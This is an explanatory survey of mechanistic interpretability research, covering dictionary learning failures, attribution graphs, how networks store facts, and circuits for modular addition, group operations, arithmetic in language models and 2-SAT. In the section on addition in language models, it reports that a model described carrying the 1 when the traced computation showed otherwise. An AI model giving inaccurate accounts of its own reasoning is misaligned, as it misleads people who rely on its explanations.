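### What the dictionaries get wrong

No dictionary reproduces the activations completely. Anthropic's dictionaries for its 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer. Larger dictionaries explain more, but Shi and colleagues report a curve, fitted to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, that levels off with 18.6% of the variance unexplained however many latents are added, though this limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes they studied. Some of the remainder may be dense structure that a sparse sum cannot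 capture. Some features, such as one language model's running count of characters, lie on a curve, which a dictionary of straight directions has to approximate in pieces.

A direction's variance is also a poor guide to its importance. At one site in a model that Braun and colleagues studied in 2024, the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first position in the text. An ordinary sparse autoencoder still used 593 latents for it, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

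As a dictionary grows, its features tend to split. A single feature for punctuation may become one latent for commas and another for question marks, with nothing left for punctuation in general. A related failure, called absorption, is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "female name" and "Lily" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are on when the text says "Lily". A dictionary with exactly those two directions reconstructs this perfectly with both latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Another dictionary might keep "female name" but replace "Lily" with a direction of length 1 halfway between the two. The halfway latent alone, at strength √2, then gives an equally perfect reconstruction with a penalty of only about 1.41λ.

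The penalty therefore favours the dictionary that misrepresents the model. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), that dictionary's general latent represents "female name except for Lily". Anyone who relied on that latent to detect female names would miss every Lily and would not learn of the exception from its label.

Larger dictionaries usually make this worse. Shi and colleagues describe SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved the reconstruction and the labels for every design, but it also increased absorption for every design except Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones so that the general features have to be useful by themselves.

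Nobody knows the true features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of which were the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 attempts to recover a known dictionary containing nested features, where one feature is never on without another. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the attempts recovered the whole dictionary.

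In an easy setting of these experiments, where every feature was equally common, the best design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. TopK allows only a fixed number of latents to be active at once, and the researchers had set that limit to the true average number of active features. Another leading design found only 3 features in the same setting. So superposition alone did not make the features unreadable, but a good reconstruction score gave almost no indication of whether a dictionary had found them.

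Other scores have the same weakness. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on real activations while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on a test of how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from its label, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding named concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits. However, the rest of each dictionary could still learn, and some tests do show a larger gap. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with random directions did much worse than trained ones at controlling an already understood circuit in a language model.

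A good label can also predict when a latent is active even if the model doesn't use that latent for anything. And a latent whose direction closely matches a feature's can still be active at the wrong times. In a toy setting from 2026, Bal found 22 features whose directions a dictionary had matched closely. Two of the matching latents in a well-trained dictionary, and as many as 17 in a degraded one, were inactive whenever their feature was present.

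### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists features but doesn't show how a model gets from one to another. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are an attempt to trace those steps one prompt at a time.

1. Researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. Instead of rebuilding an activation, it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output through a sparse set of latents. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a latent can contribute to the outputs of several later layers as well.
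2. They run the original model on a prompt and swap the transcoder in for the MLP layers. They hold the attention patterns at the values from the original run, and they add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the true outputs.
3. With attention fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, from the tokens of the prompt and from the error terms. Researchers calculate each contribution and draw it as an arrow.
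4. They remove the nodes and arrows that have little effect on the answer, label the remaining latents, and group those with similar labels.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of latents, and check whether later latents and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Sawant and Krejčí give an example of a possible path. In a sentence about Michael Jordan, a latent for "Michael Jordan" in one layer and a latent for "sport" in another might together activate a latent for "discussion about basketball".

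Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A separate score measures the share of influence on the answer that passes through labelled latents rather than error terms. Shi and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of ten million latents, so 39% of the influence passed through error terms that nobody can interpret. The score was 0.37 when they used a separate transcoder for each layer, with the same total size.

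Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show that a head copied the relevant fact to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to that fact instead of another. This omission matters a great deal for deduction, since choosing the right rule may be most of the task in a puzzle with several rules. The transcoder could also predict the MLP layers' outputs correctly while computing them differently, so the interventions on the original model are needed to test whether the graph is faithful to it.

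Each graph covers a single prompt, and combining many of them into a general account of the model has proved difficult. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) identify a central obstacle, which is that some connections between features exist only because the features' directions overlap. If a later component reads the first of the three features in the plane, it also receives −0.5 times each of the other two. A list of every connection between features would include these as two inhibitory connections. On any one prompt most features are off, so most of these accidental connections carry nothing, and the team worked on single prompts mainly to avoid them. Anyone describing the whole model has to separate them from the useful connections.

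### Reading activations as words

For each token in a model's vocabulary, the Jacobian lens (Gurnee et al., 2026) calculates how a small change to an activation would affect the probability that the model produces that token, now or later in the text. Averaging this over many texts gives one direction for each token at each layer. Each direction is already labelled with a word, so the method doesn't need a trained dictionary or a separate labelling step. Researchers can then describe an activation as a short weighted list of words. These labels are better grounded than most because they come from a connection to the model's output. In the parcel rules, G62 was easy to identify for the same reason, since it opened the chute to the aeroplane.

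In one test, researchers obtained a vector for a concept from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name. They split the vector into a part that the best 16 word directions could express, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder, which held over 90%. When they replaced the first part with the corresponding part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the remainder instead, the other concept appeared there in 5% of trials.

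The readable part was small but accounted for most of the performance on this task. Shi and colleagues note that the experiments used proprietary models, that the method misses effects a linear approximation doesn't capture, and that they found no replication. The lens is probably least useful for anything the model represents but has no single token for.

### An attempt to read stored facts neuron by neuron

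All these methods describe what a layer represents more than how its weights produce it. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind attempted the harder task of explaining how the weights do this, by studying how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The study used about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players.

The outline of the process was clear. In the earliest layers, attention heads copy the athlete's first name to the position of the surname, so the residual stream there holds the sum of the two names' representations. Five MLP layers turn this sum into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport, and later heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The team also ran the five MLP layers on their own, and the layers still identified the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names.

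In those five layers, the model has to do a kind of logic. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but we can't infer from this that a Michael Duncan or a Tim Jordan does. A neuron that only adds up evidence from a first name and a surname, and responds to both players, must also respond to at least one of the invented names. To avoid this, the layers have to compute something like "the first name is Michael AND the surname is Jordan" for every athlete.

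The team's simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons do this in one step, each recognising certain full names and writing everything the model knows about those people. It failed three tests:

- If each neuron worked independently, the five layers would not need to exchange information. But blocking the connections between them lowered the accuracy considerably.
- The same neurons should have mattered for every fact about a given person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects of the neurons were almost unrelated from one fact to the next. The one exception was a pair of facts that were both years.
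- The neurons that write the sport should have been computing the AND themselves. For the median neuron, only about 23% of the AND-like behaviour arose in its own activation function, and earlier layers had already done the rest.

Another hypothesis was that early layers scramble each full name into a nearly random code, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles Michael Smith, and later layers look up the code. If the scrambling ignored meaning, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance in the early layers, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. However, the layers did largely break up the sum of the two names, and the team thought a weaker version might be true but couldn't find a way to confirm or refute it.

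One neuron did look meaningful. It responded more to baseball players than to others, and its activation separated the two groups with a score of 89%, where 50% is chance. Replacing that activation with its average raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But "baseball" described at best part of what the neuron did, because on Wikipedia text it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". The neuron also counts against American football, and a reader of the write-up suggested that this makes the response to "goalkeeping" less odd, since a goalkeeper is evidence that the "football" in question is soccer.

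### Why a table of facts has no shorter description

The team gave up after six or seven months of full-time work and suggested that there may have been little more to find. No common rule determines which athlete plays which sport, so knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball. As a result, no description of these facts can be much shorter than the list itself, and the network has no meaningful intermediate steps to find.

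This is the best support for the third premise, but it concerns the facts being stored more than how the network stores them. If the three sports are equally common, specifying the sport of each of the 1,500 athletes takes about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes. An explicit database with a label on every row would have no shorter description either, yet a list of athletes and their sports is easy to read. The team could not read how the weights store that list. A network with one neuron per athlete would have been easy to read, but it would have used far more neurons than necessary, and nothing in training favours readable solutions over compact ones.

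They advised treating the five layers as a black box that turns a name into a vector, and studying what the vector represents and how later circuits use it.

Later work has made the storage less mysterious. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from an old model of associative memory. Each fact links a key vector k, such as the name of a country, to a value vector v, such as its capital. The memory is one matrix that adds up a contribution from every fact:

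W = Σ_j v_j · k_jᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by one of the keys gives

W · k_i = v_i (k_i · k_i) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j (k_j · k_i)

The first term is the right answer, and the second is interference from every other fact, which stays small if the keys overlap little. The researchers build an MLP layer that first transforms the keys to roughly square their overlaps, so that an overlap of 0.1 becomes about 0.01. They prove that the number of facts such a layer can store grows with its size at the best possible rate, which models that assign facts to individual neurons don't achieve.

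In such a layer, every fact affects many weights and no neuron holds a fact, but the rule for writing and reading facts fits on two lines. The researchers also prove that, under a mild condition, one can rewrite any MLP layer of this type as a memory of the examples it stores. This suggests why a search for neurons that recognise particular athletes would find so little, though it doesn't identify what the keys in a given language model stand for.

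In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer can instead store facts in its embeddings. They trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects, each with random answers for up to 16 relations similar to birthplace or occupation. Each subject's embedding became approximately a sum of vectors for that subject's answers, and the MLP layer only selected the answer for the relation in the question. To test this, the researchers froze the MLP layer and wrote new random facts into the embeddings. The model then answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training.

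Mistakes followed the same pattern. In models too small to store everything, 78–84% of errors gave the right subject's answer for the wrong relation, like giving a person's occupation when asked for their birthplace.

In this small network, the two halves of the original claim apply to neighbouring parts. The selector is a compact, rule-like mechanism that works for any set of facts, while the embeddings hold a long list in superposition. That list is also readable, since a separate linear map for each relation recovers the answers almost perfectly. In five pretrained language models, similar probes recovered real facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages well above chance, usually best between half and four-fifths of the way through the network. The evidence for those models comes only from probes, as the researchers confirmed the selection mechanism by intervention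 only in the small transformers.

### When the logic itself is distributed

Part of what the athlete study failed to interpret was logic, because the five layers were computing many ANDs. Hänni and colleagues showed that randomly connected neurons can compute the AND of every pair of inputs, so these gates don't need neurons of their own. But their proof is about very large networks, and we can infer little from it about practical sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million inputs, one factor in the formula for the number of neurons is already about 25 billion.

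Logic seems harder to compress than storage. Adler and Shavit (2024) compare the two. If only a few features are on at a time, the number of dimensions needed to store n features grows with log n. A fixed-depth network that can be set to compute any list of n ANDs needs a width that grows at least as fast as √(n log n), though a particular list might need less. For a million ANDs, √(n log n) is about 3,700, ignoring constant factors, while log n is about 14. This gives some support to the claim that logical circuits are easier to interpret, since less sharing should make them easier to read. But fitting a million gates into a few thousand neurons would still mean hundreds of gates per neuron.

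None of this shows what training produces. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair of its 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons to compute all 4,950 pairs, and a final layer read the answers from them.

Every neuron in the trained network was connected to every input, whereas the theoretical design connects each neuron to only a few. Each connection had one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. About three-quarters of the weights were positive, with no visible pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to their weights on those two inputs. The table shows each group's output when no other input is on and the bias is 0.05.

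| Group | Weights on the two inputs | Neither on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four times (A + C − B1 − B2) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No single group computes AND, but the combination in the last row does. Other combinations of the four groups give OR, XOR or any other function of the two inputs. The other inputs add noise to every neuron, which the final layer reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. A different pair of inputs divides the same 1,000 neurons into four different groups, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 answers.

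The network used this dense arrangement even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own. Newgas gives two reasons. Using more neurons per gate reduces error through averaging, at least when few inputs are on. Training also included a standard penalty on large weights, which favours many small weights over a few large ones. With ten or more inputs on at a time, the network began to learn cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs together.

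It is uncertain how far this generalises. In a related task, a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. Shi and colleagues report that when training minimised the squared error, the network handled half the inputs well and ignored the rest. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, each input used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Whether computation becomes distributed can therefore depend on a detail of the training objective.

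Newgas's circuit is a problem for the second premise because its steps have no separate locations. Researchers often look for circuits by removing components one at a time and keeping the few that matter, but in this network each neuron contributes only a little to every answer. The circuit is also a problem for the third premise, because one small table explains it even though it is as distributed as a code can be. Newgas could find this table because he knew the task in advance and had given every input and every answer its own labelled entry. In a language model, researchers would first have to discover both the task and the features.

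## Arithmetic circuits in small networks and in language models

Knowing the task in advance also helped Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain how a small transformer adds numbers. Their paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, is the best-known success of mechanistic interpretability. They trained the transformer on modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed modulus. Clocks work this way with a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The task is arithmetic rather than deduction from stated facts, but an exact rule fixes every answer. If networks carry out rules in a few discrete steps and give each step its own components, those steps should be visible in this network.

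### Adding numbers by rotation

The modulus was 113, which allows 12,769 questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It soon answered the training questions perfectly but failed on the rest, which it began to get right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

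A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total came to 113 or more. The network learned a different method.

1. The embedding places each number a on several circles, at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)). Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k is how many times the numbers go round the circle before they repeat. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the points for a and b into a point for their sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
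3. The output weights give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), added up over the five frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer scores highest.

A modulus of 7 is small enough to work through by hand. The answer to 3 + 5 is then 1, because 8 is one more than 7. The table shows the score of each candidate at frequencies 1, 2 and 3. Higher frequencies repeat these scores.

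| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

At frequency 1, the correct answer scores only 0.377 higher than its neighbours. The other frequencies also give the correct answer a score of 1, but they arrange the wrong answers differently around the circle, so a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another. With all three frequencies, the lead grows to 3.5.

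Extra frequencies help more when the modulus is larger. With a modulus of 113, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.9985, only 0.0015 below the correct answer. If the five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, which are off by 16, score about 2.59. The correct answer would win even with one frequency, so the method is exact, and the extra frequencies only widen the margin.

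### How closely the network follows the formula

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by replacing parts of the network with the formula. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and substituting it for those scores slightly improved the network's predictions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them. The output weights use only ten directions in the MLP layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. With those directions removed, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

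The first premise is that inference consists of few, discrete steps. This network uses few steps, but they are not discrete in the way that "find the rule, then look up the fact" is, because the network rotates points through continuous angles and also gives every wrong answer a score.

The second premise also needs some adjustment, because the network divides its work by frequency. A single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. For example, 44 neurons handled frequency 14. Each group of neurons does the same job on a different circle. The network represents the number 3 by a set of sines and cosines, each corresponding to a direction in a 128-dimensional embedding, rather than by a dedicated neuron. This is a distributed code, and people can read it because one formula gives the position of every number.

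Nanda and colleagues report that finding the formula took a lot of manual effort and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

### The clock and the pizza

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that networks could learn a different algorithm from the same data. They called the procedure described above the Clock. It has to multiply values for a by values for b, which attention can do because it multiplies what it copies by shares that depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer, with a modulus of 59, whose attention heads gave every position the same fixed weight. Its attention layer could only average the points for a and b, so it produced their midpoint:

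cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre, and the direction of that line depends only on a + b. The MLP layer then has to work out which line it is, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. This requires absolute values but no multiplication, and ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score for each answer is

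|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

In the example of 3 + 5 with modulus 7, the extra factor is 0.623. The correct answer now scores 0.623 and its neighbours 0.389, so the order stays the same but the lead shrinks. If the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, the factor is zero and the method fails. For example, on a 12-hour clock, the centre is the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

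The network avoids this problem by using several circles, each with different pairs of numbers opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network's accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. On individual circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Some other networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, or did not arrange the numbers on a circle.

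Neither study had explained how the MLP layer's weights do their part. According to Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, earlier researchers had described what went into the layer and what came out, and checked the description by running the inputs through it. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons in Pizza networks approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c))

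with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron has its own angle φ, and the angle in its output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights. The neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly, so the rectangles together come close to the full area, which is the score the network needs.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe a similar arrangement as a majority vote. In a network with a modulus of 23 and 512 neurons, each neuron gives a noisy signal about the answer, and the noise cancels because the angles within each frequency group are symmetrical. They also explain that each neuron comes to have one frequency because its random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, and the one that starts strongest and best aligned grows exponentially faster than the others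 during training.

This makes it hard to assign the middle step of the algorithm to anything smaller than a whole group of neurons. As in Newgas's network, each neuron contributes a little to every answer, and the explanation is short only because the neurons differ in a regular way.

### Whether one account covers these networks

Two studies from 2025 argue that the differences between these networks are smaller than they seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Since 91 is 7 × 13, the remainders of a whole number from 0 to 90 on division by 7 and by 13 determine that number. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for instance, the number must be 10. A network could therefore solve a large problem by combining the answers to smaller ones.

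A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split like this, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something close to it. A neuron with a given frequency is active for sums that lie near each other on that frequency's circle. Each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers, and only one answer fits all the groups. They found this pattern in transformers and in MLP-only networks, each with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. When the modulus did have factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that matched them.

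This unified account leaves out detail. It describes a template that different weights can carry out in different ways, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. It also doesn't explain why a one-layer network without a trainable embedding uses every available frequency, while adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues can produce the change at will, but they don't know what causes it.

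Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that trained networks learn the Clock. They analysed 703 trained networks with a modulus of 59, grouping neurons by frequency. The inputs to each group formed nearly the same disc in transformers with ordinary attention as in those with fixed attention, and this disc is the shape produced by adding the points for a and b. They also found the disc in a trained network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. They conclude that the pure Clock, in which attention rotates one point by the other's angle, is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

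If they are right, Nanda and colleagues correctly identified the frequencies and the final scoring rule but misdescribed what attention contributes. Nanda and colleagues' main ablations replaced parts of the MLP layer and the output, where the two procedures look much alike, so these tests were poor evidence about the earlier computation. Correcting this step took nearly three years, even though the network had only one layer and everybody understood its task.

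Multiplication gives a different sort of warning. Networks can also learn to multiply with a modulus, and earlier studies found that their weights contained all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the way those studies analysed the weights. With a modulus of 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
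|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with modulus 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 2 equals 3² and 4 equals 3⁴, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents. The result is 3⁶, which equals 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. Multiplication modulo 7 thus becomes addition of exponents modulo 6. When researchers sort the numbers by exponent before looking for frequencies, they find that the embedding uses only a few frequencies and that the neurons fall into clean groups. The circuit is readable only to someone who has guessed the right order for the numbers. This is the same problem as with the rotated AND gate, except that nobody rotated this network on purpose.

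### Rival accounts of reordering

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two that can always be undone. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, in which combining two elements means carrying out one reordering after the other. Researchers have also trained one-hidden-layer networks on this group and explained the networks in different ways.

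In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the networks turn each reordering into a matrix and multiply the matrices. The matrices belong to a few basic types called irreducible representations, which play the same role as frequencies in modular addition. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2023) studied the same task but explained the networks through cosets, sets such as "all the reorderings that move object 2 to position 4". On their account, individual neurons separate the answers in such a set from those outside it.

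Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions were true of individual neurons, but that neither explained how the neurons work together. They also found that each circuit is built on a small set of vectors that the matrices rearrange. For one common type of matrix, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The circuit needs a neuron for every pair of these vectors, or 25 in all. This explains why networks learn this type much more often than another type of the same size, which had been a puzzle in the earlier work. The other type needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

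*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the matrix account by proving that, in an idealised form of training, each neuron converges to one irreducible representation. McCracken and colleagues suspect that approximate cosets will cover all groups, but they had not tested this on groups between modular addition and full reordering.

Stander and colleagues supported their coset account with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew this account could not be correct, and the results pointed in the same direction. Passing these interventions is therefore weak evidence for an explanation, although failing them might refute it.

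### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test, so they used one from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works. A correct explanation of the network should allow a shorter proof, because many inputs no longer need separate checks. Gross and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how much accuracy the proof guarantees.

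They tried this on 151 small transformers that picked the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head and no MLP layer, and used a simple algorithm in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. It gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down. The table shows average results for some of the proofs.

| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
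|---|---|---|
| Nothing, every input is run | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of the error | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Splitting the network into paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee much more, because the weights only approximately follow the description "attend to the largest number and copy it", even though it looks complete. The small deviations do little harm in the actual network, but a proof that doesn't include the reason has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Over several matrices, the assumed error can become far larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues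 suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such noise stays harmless.

This further qualifies the first premise. A two-step algorithm can run on weights that have no comparably short description, so having few steps is weak evidence that the whole circuit is easy to explain.

The proofs did help to separate the accounts of reordering. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and used their explanation to calculate a guarantee for each, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The guarantee was at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and close to zero for about half. When they inspected the networks with near-zero guarantees, they found that many did not fit the explanation, for instance because they lacked neurons for some of the pairs. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues are careful about that last result, since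 a proof can also fail because its worst-case assumptions are too harsh. They had set out to explain all 100 networks, and learned only from the failed proofs that they understood roughly half.

### Addition in language models

Unlike a small network trained on a single task, a language model learns addition from text along with everything else, and uses the same components for other purposes. Three studies of how language models add have reached conclusions that are hard to combine.

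Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent numbers on something like a helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, and the rest moves around four circles, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The position on the 10-number circle gives the last digit. The description has nine parameters, one for the steady part and two (a sine and a cosine) for each circle. At some layers, a helix for the sum a + b fitted the model's activations better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

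In one model, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 read the answer from it with the help of a few attention heads. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the Clock algorithm. The later dispute over the small networks is a reason for caution, because a Pizza network also ends up with a representation of a + b. Finding a helix for the sum therefore doesn't show how the layers computed it.

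Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons and reached almost the opposite conclusion, that language models add using a "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron responds to a simple numerical pattern and raises the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron in layer 30 raises the scores of tokens such as "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers classified it partly as a detector of results between 4 and 6. No single heuristic is enough to add two numbers, but the correct answer is usually the one that most of the heuristics support.

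In 2025, Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how its model Claude adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the total at about 92, and the other works out exactly that the last digit is 5. Together, these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as schools teach it, which did not match the graph.

In all three accounts, the model combines several partial clues about the answer, some about its size and some about its last digit, instead of working through the digits from right to left and carrying. This is much as the small networks combine frequencies. The heuristics and the helix may describe the same layers. A neuron that responds to the linear part of the helix would look like a detector for a range of results, and one that responds to the circle of period 10 would look like a detector for a last digit.

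The helix and heuristics accounts differ on whether anything in the model deserves to be called an algorithm. If the helix account is right, the model has an organised representation of the whole sum before it chooses an answer, and one formula describes that representation. The second premise then holds up reasonably well, at least at the level of whole layers. If the heuristics account is right, there is no such formula, and a full explanation would have to list the rules. The model's arithmetic would then be closer to the table of athletes and their sports than to a logical derivation. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding as an open problem.

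Researchers also cannot safely assume that a language model solves a task as a small network would. Finding the month four months after October, for example, is addition modulo 12. Small networks learn circular representations that fit the modulus for this kind of problem. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama instead uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts, so searching Llama for the small networks' circuit would mean looking for the wrong algorithm.

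## Small networks trained on logic and search

Modular addition has an exact rule, but the task doesn't involve working out what follows from a set of facts. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a task closer to deduction, in which a small transformer was trained on satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true together. A conclusion follows from some facts exactly when the facts and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true, so a program that decides satisfiability can also check deductions.

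The network was trained on 2-SAT, a simple version of the satisfiability problem in which every condition, or clause, requires at least one of two statements to be true, as in "a or not c". Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables. The network had to answer SAT if some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfied every clause, and UNSAT otherwise. It had two layers, each with one attention step and 512 MLP neurons. After training on 1.2 million formulas, half of them satisfiable, it answered 99.76% of unseen formulas correctly.

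### Checking every case

2-SAT can be solved by deduction in time proportional to the length of the formula. Each clause gives two rules. For example, "a or b" gives "if a is false, then b is true" and "if b is false, then a is true". The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable a, the rules lead from "a is true" to "a is false" and from "a is false" back to "a is true".

The network learned to try all 32 possible assignments of true and false to the five variables instead.

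1. The first layer parses the formula. At the second half of each clause, the attention head attends mostly to the two statements in that clause, so the residual stream there comes to represent the whole clause.
2. At the last position, the second layer's four heads collect the clauses, and 34 of the 512 neurons check the formula against particular assignments.
3. The output weights add up the activations of these 34 neurons, all of which favour SAT. If the total is high enough, the network answers SAT. The other neurons have almost no effect on the answer.

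The assignment TTFFF makes a and b true and c, d and e false. It breaks a clause only if both halves of the clause come from the list "not a, not b, c, d, e". Palumbo and colleagues describe how one neuron could detect such clauses. The neuron has a positive bias, and any such clause that the heads pick up subtracts more than the bias, so the neuron is active only if the formula contains none.

The attention patterns revealed the first step but were misleading about the second. Each head in the second layer attends more to clauses containing certain statements, and a researcher could easily base an explanation on that pattern. Palumbo and colleagues think this would have been a mistake, because the checking is visible only when one analyses the heads together with the neurons they feed.

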